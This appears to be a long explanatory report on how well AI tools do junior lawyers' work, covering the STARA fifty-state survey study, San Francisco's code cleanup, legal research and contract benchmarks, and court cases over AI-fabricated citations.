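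Afane and colleagues make a similar comparison with a system that always answers "yes," and conclude that both commercial tools did worse. They use the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Lexis+ AI scored 0.41 and Westlaw AI scored 0.64. For a system that always answers "yes," the paper's text gives a score of 73 percent and its table gives 0.67. The table's figure is correct if half the answers are "yes," which is roughly true only after the corrections to the answer key. The commercial tools were graded on the original key, where always answering "yes" would score about 0.59. So Lexis+ AI did worse than a system that always answers "yes," but Westlaw AI did slightly better.

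### Too many laws or too few

One of the 40 question types shows how the two commercial tools failed in opposite ways. To qualify for unemployment benefits, a worker normally needs enough wages in the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. The Labor Department listed 38 states that let a worker who falls short count a different period, usually a more recent one.

Westlaw AI named 49 states, including 37 of the 38 on the department's list, for 97 percent recall and 76 percent precision. Despite these scores, a lawyer learns very little from a tool that names almost every state. Lexis+ AI named 19 states, 15 of them on the list, for 39 percent recall and 79 percent precision. STARA named 37 states, 35 of them on the list, for 92 percent recall and 95 percent precision.

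Westlaw AI often cited a law on a related subject as if it answered the question. When asked whether Alaska can deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, it answered "yes" and cited four provisions, none of which allows the deduction. They cover child support, arrangements with other states, overpaid unemployment benefits, and collection within the food stamp program.

It also made things up. Some states let employers pay extra into the unemployment fund to get a lower tax rate, and Westlaw AI reported that Tennessee did so with a 120-day deadline. The statute it retrieved is real, but the section it cited contains no deadline and doesn't mention voluntary payments.

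Lexis+ AI was more cautious and missed most of the laws it should have found. Its answers also depended on how many states it searched at once. When Afane and colleagues repeated 24 questions, searching three states at a time, half the answers changed and accuracy rose from 66 to 83 percent. A lawyer might get a better survey by running 17 small searches instead of one large one, although 24 questions are too few to be sure.

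Missed laws are harder for a supervising lawyer to catch than wrongly flagged ones, because a wrong "no" comes without a citation that someone could read and reject.

### What the attorneys missed

The answer key also had mistakes. Some states run self-employment assistance programs, which let people keep receiving unemployment benefits while they start a business. The Labor Department's attorneys listed ten states that had such a program or a law authorizing one. STARA found nine of the ten and named five more: California, Maryland, Minnesota, Vermont and Washington.

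Afane and colleagues looked up all five and concluded that STARA was right. Maryland and Vermont had active programs. California and Washington had laws that allowed a program, though neither was running one. Minnesota was more debatable because its program has a different name, and the researchers counted it as equivalent. The attorneys may have left it out on purpose.

The team therefore checked every case in which STARA had answered "yes" and the department's tables implied "no." In 135 of the 181 cases, the team found that the law existed. Another 44 were errors of reasoning, many of which involved expired rules still printed in the code. In the remaining two, STARA had cited the wrong state's law. Crediting STARA with the 135 raised its accuracy from 83 to 92 percent.

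Judged by the same corrections, the attorneys were also about 92 percent accurate, assuming they were wrong on 135 of 1,647 questions. Both figures are probably a little high, since nobody rechecked the questions that STARA and the attorneys had both answered "no." Still, on this test an AI system roughly equaled specialists who had far more time than a junior associate would get.

STARA and the attorneys also made different mistakes. When two answers to a yes-or-no question differ, one must be right. STARA's answers differed from the department's on about 250 questions, including the 69 laws that the attorneys listed and STARA missed. A team updating the tables could review those 250 closely and spot-check the other 1,400 or so.

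More than a third of STARA's 69 misses came from two question types, on part-time work and on nonprofit employers. The keyword filter seems to have removed some of the relevant laws because their wording varied so much. Other misses were rules that the department's tables include but that appear only in regulations or official guidance, and STARA searched only statutes for this test.

### How much weight the test can bear

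Stanford researchers wrote the test, built the best-performing system and decided which corrections to accept. Daniel Ho, who directs RegLab, is an author of all three papers. The Labor Department wrote the original answer key for its own purposes, and STARA was well ahead on that key too, which limits how much the researchers' overlapping roles could have skewed the results. The 92 percent figure deserves more caution because it depends on the team's own reading of the disputed laws.

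The team corrected the key only for STARA, because Westlaw AI had 596 apparent false positives and checking them all would have taken too long. On three question types that the researchers checked for every tool, 7 of STARA's 9 apparent false positives were correct, compared with 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 for Westlaw AI. The correction would probably not have changed the tools' ranking. Even if Westlaw AI had answered "yes" in all 135 corrected cases, its accuracy would have risen only to about 66 percent.

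Westlaw AI was also at a disadvantage because it accepted only 300 characters per query, while Lexis+ AI accepted 5,000, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from its questions. For a question about farm workers, the other systems received more than 1,500 characters explaining what counts as farm work and what counts as a difference from federal law. A lawyer using Westlaw AI would have faced the same 300-character limit. According to the paper, the questions themselves were identical, but in one printed example, Westlaw AI's question is about gross misconduct and the other tools' question is about drugs and alcohol. This may just be a mistake in the appendix.

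All the questions came from one field of law, in which the states follow a common federal framework, making their laws easier to compare than in many other fields. The answer key dates from 2023, so a tool could lose points for correctly reading a law that has since changed. Clients also rarely want just a "yes" or "no." The retailer in the earlier example needs a deadline, a citation and any exceptions for each state.

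### Are minutes enough?

LexisNexis' advertisement *Cut Multi-State Legal Research from Weeks to Minutes with Lexis+ AI* (2025) offers "a quick background task with validated results." Asked how reliable the summaries are, the company answers that each one links to the law, so an attorney can check it with one click. The links help attorneys check the laws in the tool's table, but not find the ones it leaves out. In the Stanford test, the tool missed 71 percent of the laws.

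Afane and colleagues also criticize Westlaw's promise to "save hours or even days." That line comes from Thomson Reuters' page *50 State Surveys*, which seems to describe an older product, a set of ready-made surveys that the company updates once a year. The line is therefore weak evidence of what the company claims for its AI tool.

STARA was slower, taking about 20 minutes to answer five questions for one state, or 16.6 hours for all fifty. That is 3.3 hours per question, or about 50 minutes with four searches running at once. Each state can be searched independently, so with enough computing power STARA could search all fifty at the same time and answer the five questions in roughly 20 minutes. "Minutes" is therefore a realistic running time for a good system, but it doesn't include the time a lawyer spends defining the question and checking the answers.

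Law firms can't buy STARA. It covers the codes of all fifty states but is in a closed trial aimed at policymakers and researchers, according to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But the method is public and can run on any capable language model. The version that searched for federal crimes used Llama 3.3, which Meta released in 2024. A legal publisher that already owns the state codes could build something similar with a much better model, so the poor results of the commercial tools may not last long.

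### Newer tests

LexisNexis has already released a new version of its survey feature. In April, UNC Law Library's *Coming Soon* (2026) compared it with Westlaw's AI tool, using a single request for a survey on intentional infliction of emotional distress, a ground for suing someone over outrageous conduct. The Lexis feature found no statutes or regulations for most states. Westlaw's tool returned more results but had no entry for Mississippi. An older Westlaw product, which relies on an index instead of generative AI, returned results for all fifty states.

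The comparison shows that the tools still disagreed, but it doesn't show which was right. Courts, not legislatures, created most of the law on this subject, so "no statutes" may often have been the correct answer. The librarians warned that a longer list isn't necessarily more accurate.

A broader study of legal research, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), included one fifty-state survey among its 200 questions. ChatGPT and a group of practicing lawyers both gave substantively correct and complete answers but cited too few authoritative sources. One specialized legal product timed out, and another relied on an incomplete summary from a secondary source. A single question is limited evidence, but it shows that a general chatbot could already answer a fifty-state survey correctly in July 2025, when Vals AI collected the answers.

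*CrossLex* (2026), a test published in August, covers the laws of China, Germany and California and reports that language models have persistent difficulty comparing them. It includes only one American state, so it doesn't show how well a model would do on a fifty-state survey.

No one has yet published a LaborBench score for the strongest models of late 2026. The general models that Hariri and Ho tested are now several generations old, so their 66 percent score is a poor guide to what a current model could do with the same statutes. Better models should help most with reasoning errors, such as confusing 20 days with 20 weeks, but they won't find a law that the search fails to retrieve.

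### San Francisco tries it

San Francisco has used STARA for real legal work. In 2024 voters approved a plan to streamline the city's commissions, but nobody had a complete list of them. The municipal code and the city's resolutions run to almost 16 million words, and they create commissions under names such as "board," "council" and "working group."

STARA searched all of it in 20 minutes, for 86 cents in computing costs. It found all 111 commissions already known to be in those texts, plus 33 more, with a precision of 94 percent. Two city employees searched part of the code by hand for about two hours. One found 60 percent of the known commissions in that part, and the other 86 percent. From their pace, Surani and colleagues estimated that the full job would take a person 8 to 13.5 hours and cost about $3,000. That estimate rests on only two people, and the comparison leaves out the time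 needed to check STARA's results.

The city attorney's office then used STARA to list every report that local law requires city departments to write. It found 528. City lawyers checked each result by hand and asked the departments which reports they still needed. In June 2025 the office proposed deleting 140 and changing 34, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025). One of the 140 was a report due every two years on newspaper racks that the city had already removed.

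The city attorney, David Chiu, said the tool had saved "countless hours." But Apolitical, a website for public servants, reported in a case study written with AI's help that only the search was faster. Checking the results, consulting the departments and drafting the proposal took about as long as they would have without AI.

The city's Board of Supervisors approved the ordinance seven to four in July 2026, more than a year after the city attorney proposed it. By then it was 362 pages long. Mission Local (2026) reported that the board's clerk and several supervisors had struggled to understand all the changes, and that Supervisor Myrna Melgar had used the AI model Claude for help. Opponents objected to voting on so many changes at once, and to auditing the city's surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. Before the vote, supervisors restored several of the reports, including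 one on domestic violence data.

The reported objections were about which reports the public still needed, not whether STARA had found the right provisions. The city had never asked the AI which reports were still needed. STARA took minutes to do the search, which would have taken up most of a junior lawyer's time on the project.

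## How much of a junior lawyer's other work can AI do?

AI now matches or beats lawyers on many of the separate tasks junior associates do, such as answering research questions and drafting contract clauses. It is much less reliable at finishing a whole assignment without leaving something out. In November 2026, the best model in one demanding test met 96 percent of the individual requirements but fully completed only 27 percent of the assignments.

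Suppose a law firm's client wants to buy a chain of shops. A junior associate may do document review, which here means reading the chain's leases and supply contracts to find any that the other side can cancel if the business changes hands. If a clause is unclear, the associate looks for court decisions on similar wording and explains the answer to a partner in a memo. Later the associate writes first drafts of the simpler agreements and marks up, or "redlines", the versions that the seller's lawyers send back.

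Tests of AI exist for each of these tasks, but almost none compare it with junior associates. The human participants are usually experienced lawyers or law students, and a junior associate's ability probably falls between the two.

### Research questions

In an October 2025 study, Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, gave 200 legal research questions to four AI products and a group of lawyers. Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith supplied the questions and reference answers. The lawyers came from a US firm, had experience doing research for clients, and could use anything except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

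The lawyers averaged 71 percent for accuracy, according to LawSites, a legal technology blog. ChatGPT scored 80 percent. Of three specialized products, Counsel Stack scored 81 percent, Alexi 80 and Midpage 79. The lawyers took about 23 minutes per question on average, while the AI products took seconds or minutes.

The specialized products averaged 76 percent for citing good authority, compared with 70 percent for ChatGPT. The lawyers did better than AI on four of the ten question types, especially where the answer depended on context, several states' laws or judgment. They also received fewer scores of zero. Vals AI thinks the lawyers often had the right answer but lost points because they wrote briefly and left out parts of the reference answer. Some of AI's lead may therefore come from its longer answers.

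In the study, AI did better than the lawyers on three-quarters of the questions, by an average of 31 percentage points. Where the lawyers did better, they led by an average of 9 points. Those margins imply an overall gap of about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the lawyers scored 69 percent overall and the AI products 74 to 78 percent, a gap of only 5 to 9 points. The margins may compare the lawyers with the best AI answer to each question, which would make AI look stronger than any single product was.

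The results don't include the three largest sellers of AI legal research. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and vLex withdrew before publication, saying the test wasn't designed for the kind of tool it sells to large organizations, LawSites reported. Vals AI lets any company withdraw its product before the results come out, so the published scores may make legal AI products as a group look better than they are. Vals AI also has at least one of the tested companies as a customer.

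### Why 80 percent and 43 percent can both be right

AI scored much lower on Vals AI's next research test. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions, and the best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9 percent fully correct. Each model worked as an agent that could take many steps by itself. It searched the web and a database of court opinions, read what it found, and decided when to submit an answer, with a limit of three hours.

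The questions in Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) were harder than those in the 2025 study, some of which asked for little more than the holding of a named Supreme Court decision. A sample question on the new test's public leaderboard concerns a Virginia trucking company that leased two refrigerated trailers. Both trailers broke down, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the lease required the trucking company to keep paying no matter what. The researcher has to say whether the trucking company can stop paying and whether the leasing company is responsible for the defects. The answer depends on special rules for finance leases, in which the leasing company supplies the money and the customer chooses the goods, but the question never uses that term.

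The scoring was also stricter. Practicing attorneys wrote a list of required elements for each answer, about nine on average, and a model got credit only if it included all of them. A single invalid web address among its citations also failed the whole answer. If a model had a 91 percent chance of meeting each of nine requirements, and the chances were independent, it would meet all nine only 43 percent of the time:

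0.91⁹ ≈ 0.43

With partial credit, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.4 percent, slightly above the products in the 2025 study. Newer models answered harder questions about as well, so most of the apparent drop from 80 percent to 42.9 percent comes from a scoring rule that gave nothing for an incomplete answer.

A partner may have good reason to prefer the strict rule, because the client may lose if a memo omits the exception that decides the case, even if the other eight points are good. Across the 13 models in this test, 29.5 percent of answers lacked at least one element that the attorneys had weighted most heavily, such as the central legal conclusion.

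But no lawyers took the test, so it is unclear how often a junior associate would be fully correct. The lawyers in the 2025 study lost points for incomplete answers, and they would have lost more under all-or-nothing scoring. The grading is also somewhat uncertain. A language model graded the answers. In a trial on 45 of them, it agreed with the majority of three attorneys 86.7 percent of the time about whether an answer was fully correct, while the attorneys agreed with each other 87.9 percent of the time.

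Without search, Claude Opus 4.8 was fully correct on only 8.7 percent of the questions. A lawyer who asks a hard question of a chatbot that can't look anything up will therefore get much worse research than the scores with search suggest.

Newer models do better. On November 5, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard with 55.8 percent, or 116 of the 208 test questions. Three models followed with 55.3 percent, one fewer correct answer. Gemini 4 Carbon took 52 minutes and cost $8.74 per question on average. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max, one of the three models just behind it, took about five minutes and cost 59 cents.

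Newer models don't always do better at research, however. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4 percent, slightly less than the company's older GPT-5.5. Results also vary by field. The best score was 80 percent in health law but only 45.5 percent in family law, which had just 22 questions. Every model did worse when it had to reconcile conflicting authorities, such as contradictory court decisions. Vals AI says the test covers the kind of research that junior associates and paralegals do routinely. If so, AI can do a good deal of a junior's research in minutes, but someone still has to work out which answers are incomplete.

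### Memos

A junior lawyer writing a memo has to explain the law as well as find it. Salinas et al. (2026) tested how well AI explains contract law by having law professors compare its answers with those of other professors. The professors wrote 40 questions that a student might ask after class, answered them, and then chose between pairs of answers without knowing which came from AI, according to Stanford Report (2026). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won 75.9 percent of its comparisons with the professors and did better than all but one of them.

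This is strong evidence that AI can write clear legal analysis, because the professors judging the answers were experts and the people AI competed against were much more experienced than a junior associate. But the professors were choosing the better answer for a student, and the better answer can still be incomplete. A memo for a partner has to apply a particular state's law to a client's facts and cite decisions that are still valid.

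An experiment at the University of Minnesota came closer to an associate's assignment. Four law professors randomly divided about 100 second- and third-year law students into two groups. Each student played an associate writing a memo for a partner. The memo had to combine five sources into a single statement of the law, with its elements and exceptions. Its subject was restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it changes hands, which few students would have known about. The students had up to 75 minutes, and one group could use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

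Students with AI finished sooner and wrote memos that were 50 to 70 percent better, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. The professors supplied all five sources, so the experiment tested how well students could combine material rather than find it. This result and the research tests suggest that AI's main weakness in memos is leaving things out. Its writing is already good enough to help a new lawyer.

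### Document review

In document review, a junior lawyer reads many pages to find a few facts, and a good AI assistant should be able to point to the right page. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built such an assistant for the Los Angeles courts, described in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. A default judgment is a ruling for the side that sued because the other side never responded. Before granting one to a company that buys unpaid debts, the court has to check that the company's paperwork meets several legal requirements. Each case file is about 55 pages long.

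The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and then randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each. The assistant, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, recommended an answer on each requirement and linked it to highlighted passages in the file. The team had three trained law students review each case and treated the majority view as the right answer.

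| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | Time saved with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the lawsuit came in time | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
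| Sworn statement | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

On average, students with the assistant were 25.9 percent faster, and their accuracy rose from about 88 to 94 percent. They saved the most time when they would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact, and the least when the evidence was in an obvious place. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for other tasks where a person can check an answer faster than they can find it.

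In the table, the assistant alone averaged about 93 percent accuracy, and having a student review its work raised that by only about a point, a difference that could be due to chance. The students caught most of its mistakes, but they also accepted some that students working alone had avoided. Some defects were difficult for everyone. Only six of the reviewed cases had a gap in the record of who owned the debt, and students found three of them with or without AI.

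A 26 percent saving is also much smaller than the change from days to minutes in the warning attributed to Roberts. The students still had to decide every point themselves, which limited their speed. If an associate who bills 1,900 hours a year spent 500 of them on similar review, the assistant would save about 130 hours, or 7 percent of the total. A firm would save far more if AI reviewed the routine documents alone and associates checked a sample. The trial's accuracy figures make this option attractive, but the firm would be responsible to its client for whatever the AI missed.

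### Drafting and marking up contracts

LegalBenchmarks.ai, a research group, also compared AI with lawyers at drafting contracts. It gave 30 tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. According to LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), 56.7 percent of the lawyers' drafts were reliable, meaning factually accurate and legally adequate. The AI tools averaged 57 percent, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3 percent. The lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task, while the tools took seconds.

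The best lawyer scored 70 percent, which is 21 reliable drafts out of 30, against Gemini's 22. The human sample also seems to have been very small. The study assessed 450 drafts, or 15 per task, and 13 of each 15 came from AI tools, leaving two from people. It is reasonable to conclude that good AI tools could write short, routine clauses about as well as experienced lawyers in 2025, but the study can't show that AI was better.

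On tasks with high legal risk, 83 percent of drafts from specialized AI tools and 55 percent from general tools included a warning about the risk, while none of the lawyers' drafts did. One such risk was a penalty clause that a New York court might have refused to enforce. On a different task, one lawyer wrote a 9 percent penalty instead of the 10 percent requested, while every AI tool used the correct figure. But the lawyers were better at understanding what a client wanted and at avoiding unnecessary concessions to the other side. When a task combined a template, a term sheet, emails and a screenshot, only a lawyer extracted all the company details correctly.

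Marking up a contract during a negotiation depends more on those commercial skills, and AI scores lower. Zhang and colleagues report that the best model earned 50 percent of the available points on RedlineBench, a test of contract mark-up, and 58 percent on ContractBench, a test of contract review. Both tests come from their employer, micro1. They don't report a lawyer's score on either, so a junior associate might not do much better.

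### Which lawyers gain most?

An average improvement can hide large differences between people. In the last part of the Minnesota experiment, every student had 20 minutes to revise a memo using AI. Students with weaker drafts often improved them, but some with stronger drafts made them worse. A consultant who had commented on the study before publication called this a "leveling effect" in Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*.

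Daniel Schwarcz, one of the four professors, said that tiredness and time pressure may have contributed, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Students whose first drafts scored unusually well, partly by luck, would also tend to do less well on the next attempt, with or without AI. No group revised its memos without AI, so the experiment can't separate that tendency from the effect of the tool.

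Earlier trials found a similar pattern with models that are now obsolete. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4 helped students with simple multiple-choice questions on law school exams but not with complex essays, and that the effect depended heavily on the student's existing ability. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reported the first randomized trial on realistic legal tasks. GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently, and the least skilled students gained the most.

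By the end of 2024, AI was improving the quality of law students' work as well as their speed. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and vLex's Vincent AI, which uses retrieval. Students' productivity rose by 50 to 130 percent on five of six tasks. If that means work completed per hour, a ten-hour assignment would take about four to seven hours. The quality of their work improved on four of the six, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine.

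If AI helps weaker lawyers most, a firm may care less about how talented its new associates are, and juniors may be able to take on harder work sooner. If juniors can do that, it would support Wingens's argument for hiring more of them. But these trials compared stronger students with weaker ones, not junior lawyers with senior ones. A partner with 20 years' experience might gain more than any student, because the partner can quickly spot errors in a draft. Schwarcz also co-authored all four studies, so it would be valuable for other researchers to test the same question.

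Evidence from practicing lawyers is older and less rigorous. In its own experiment over a few months, the law firm Ashurst found that AI cut drafting time in half (Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers’ Drafting Time in Half, UK’s Ashurst Says*). In a month-long pilot for legal aid staff, who serve people with low incomes, 90 percent said AI had made them more productive, but only a quarter reported a medium to high increase (Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*). People's impressions of their own productivity can be wrong, and a firm that has just bought a tool has some reason to want it to succeed.

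### Whole assignments

A partner usually gives an associate a file and an instruction, and the associate has to decide what matters. In May 2026 the AI company Harvey published a test that copies this arrangement. Each task consists of an instruction, a client's documents, and a piece of work that the AI has to produce for review (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*).

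One published example resembles the purchase of the chain of shops. The model receives an internal memo and a set of contracts from a company that a client wants to buy. It must find every provision that a sale could trigger, such as a landlord's right to refuse a new tenant, and write a report for the deal team.

The first version of Harvey's LAB test had more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of practice, and lawyers wrote over 75,000 criteria for grading them, according to LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026). An assignment passes only if it meets every one of its criteria, which average about 60 per task. Harvey, recently valued at $11 billion, sells AI to law firms, and a test on which ordinary models do badly could help it sell a product built on top of them. Outside companies now run the test on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private, so models are less likely to have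 seen the answers, but Harvey still writes the tasks and the criteria.

Zhang and colleagues report that the best model's pass rate rose from about 7 percent in May to 25 percent in October. By November 19, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 27.1 percent on a corrected version of the test, according to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), but that score isn't comparable with the earlier ones. Harvey had removed 17 criteria that no model could have met. If each belonged to a different task, 14 percent of the tasks had been impossible to pass, so the earlier scores may have understated what AI could do.

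A second company, Artificial Analysis, adds a check for statements that the client's documents don't support. An assignment with a serious unsupported statement gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. Astra for Law 6.2, an OpenAI product for legal work, leads Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* with a score of 20.8 percent.

| Test | Model | Requirements met | Fully correct |
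|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Research Bench | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 42.9% |
| Harvey's tasks, run by Vals AI | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| Harvey's tasks, run by Artificial Analysis | Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8% |
| Harvey's tasks, run by Artificial Analysis | Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 96.0% | 8.9% |

The models met a larger share of the requirements on Harvey's tasks than on the research questions but fully completed fewer of them, largely because a task with 60 requirements offers many more chances to fail than a question with nine. If the private tasks have about as many requirements as the rest, Gemini 4 Argon misses roughly two per task. A partner might be pleased to get such a draft from a first-year associate, but wouldn't know which two points were missing, and finding them may mean going back through the contracts.

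The last row shows that Muse Spark 1.3 Max, which met more of the criteria than Astra for Law, made an average of 1.68 seriously misleading statements per assignment, compared with 0.03 for Astra. A firm's choice of model can matter a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed only 5 percent of the tasks in Vals AI's November run, although its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had been among the leaders in legal research two weeks earlier.

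*Parthenon Law* (2026), a paper on an AI system for legal work, points out that Harvey's test has no scores from lawyers either. Lawyers would almost certainly fail some of the tasks, since experienced ones wrote reliable drafts only 57 percent of the time on LegalBenchmarks.ai's much shorter assignments. A low pass rate therefore shows that AI's work needs checking, but not that a junior associate's work would need less checking.

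*Parthenon Law* estimates that one of Harvey's assignments would take a lawyer 3 to 20 hours, depending on its complexity, and 12.6 hours on average. Gemini 4 Argon produced a draft in 29 minutes at a cost of $10.55. If a lawyer could check and repair that draft in three hours, the whole job would take about 3.5 hours, or 72 percent less time than the average. Most of that saving would disappear if the lawyer had to reread every document to find what the draft had missed.

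Either a junior associate or a partner could do the three hours of checking. An associate costs less, but a partner is more likely to notice that something is missing.

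## Are AI's mistakes like a young lawyer's mistakes?

Many of AI's mistakes are ones young lawyers also make, such as overlooking exceptions, getting deadlines wrong and citing outdated law. But AI also invents court decisions, which a young lawyer could hardly do by accident, and its wrong answers are often worded as confidently as its right ones. The lawyer who signs the work is responsible for its mistakes, whether AI or a young lawyer made them.

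Roberts said that "AI will make mistakes, but so do young lawyers." Good figures for comparing the two are hard to find, because courts publish decisions about AI fabrications but nobody keeps a similar record of junior associates' misreadings. The closest comparison is the Stanford test on unemployment laws, in which an AI system and government attorneys were each right about 92 percent of the time. Those attorneys were specialists, so a young lawyer might well have done worse. Roberts's comparison is reasonable if we consider only how often each makes mistakes.

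### Familiar and unfamiliar mistakes

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of legal AI agents into 27 kinds. Nineteen concern the law or the facts, and most of those would be familiar to any partner who supervises juniors, such as giving the wrong deadline, ignoring an exception or mixing up the parties. Inventing a legal source and inventing a fact are different. A tired associate may misread a case, but won't accidentally write down the name, court and page number of a case that doesn't exist.

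Invented facts can be as serious as invented law. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. In an Ohio case, a lawyer's filing attributed inflammatory statements to a prosecutor who had never made them. The Supreme Court of Ohio (2026) recorded that the lawyer admitted one of his staff had used AI.

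Other errors are much harder to see. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes Harvey's research on AI-written briefs, which found that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. The cases cited are real, and a young lawyer could make any of these mistakes.

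Hicks works for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records and offers a free tool for looking up citations. The tool can show that a case doesn't exist, so AI's most notorious mistake, inventing cases, is also the easiest to catch. Someone has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the point. A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a decision, can show whether it is still good law. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute is likely to notice a needless concession.

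### Where fabricated citations come from

A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next. American case citations follow a strict format: the names of the parties, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports, a page number, and usually the court and year. A model learns this format from a huge number of examples, but its training text may mention an obscure case only a few times, or never. If a lawyer asks for a case that supports a point, the model can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist, because predicting text doesn't involve checking whether the case is real.

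Retrieval reduces the problem because the model can copy names and numbers from real decisions. Afane and colleagues noted that the fabrications reported in court cases had come largely from consumer chatbots rather than commercial research products. But a search can miss the right decision, and the model may then fill the gap from its training. Even when the search finds the right decision, the model can misdescribe it.

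Zhou and colleagues gave their agents search tools, but the agents still ran the wrong searches and misread the results. Every system made at least one error in 89 percent or more of its attempts. That figure is a poor guide to everyday work, because the questions concerned Chinese law and the researchers deliberately kept many that other models couldn't answer. The agents also sometimes reached the right answer for the wrong reason, which is still a serious fault in a brief because the other side will read the reasons.

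UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17 to 33 percent in American legal research products. Their definition of a hallucination includes citing a real source for a claim it doesn't support. The products have changed since those tests, so the rates may now be lower.

### How many cases there are

The best-known count comes from Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. He had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to Amanda Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (*ABA Journal*, 2026).

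Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a citation. It also includes some decisions in which the use of AI was only alleged. It covers dozens of countries, with the best coverage in the United States. It leaves out inventions that nobody noticed, those that a lawyer caught before filing, and anything AI got wrong in a memo or contract that never reached a judge.

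Hicks reports that most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Charlotin doesn't think the total is large, all things considered.

The number of new cases has also been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in a little over half of the fourth. He mainly credits better AI. The fourth-quarter figure may grow as he learns of more decisions, but the earlier decline is notable because lawyers seem to have been using AI more. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that AI helped write about 5 percent of complaints filed by lawyers in Santa Clara County, California, in 2024 and about a third in 2026. Even with the decline, 2026 accounts for 1,390 of the 2,334 cases, more than all earlier years combined.

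### Three failures of checking

Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on April 9, 2026. The motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that didn't exist, according to Legal Cheek (2026). Opposing counsel, Boies Schiller Flexner, found errors and told the court. On April 18, Andrew Dietderich, who co-leads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, apologized to the judge in a letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026).

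Two safeguards failed at Sullivan & Cromwell. Before using AI, its lawyers had to take a course in which they were told to "trust nothing and verify everything," according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026). The firm's standard review of the motion also missed the errors, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*. The firm then reviewed its other filings in the case and found no more hallucinations.

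The second case involved Richard Rollo, a senior lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger, one of Delaware's most prominent firms. On January 22, 2026, he filed a brief in the state's Court of Chancery in a dispute over who should advance legal fees. Five days later his opponents pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, invented quotations and false statements of law. Rollo acknowledged the next day that AI had helped revise the text, blamed an oversight in a paralegal's check, and filed a corrected brief.

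The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. For example, the new brief still cited a 2002 decision for the principle that people who manage others' interests almost always have a personal financial stake in the organization. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) found in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that the decision concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and doesn't mention that principle. When the opponents complained again, Rollo accused them of seeking a "litigation advantage."

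Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of the AI search tool he had used, according to Brinsa. He left the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, and he filed the brief without reading the authorities himself or rechecking the citations. In November the judge ordered him to personally pay the court $2,500. She spared the firm because it had required an experienced lawyer to review AI's output and had trained more than 200 employees. Rollo's clients had already won the fee dispute.

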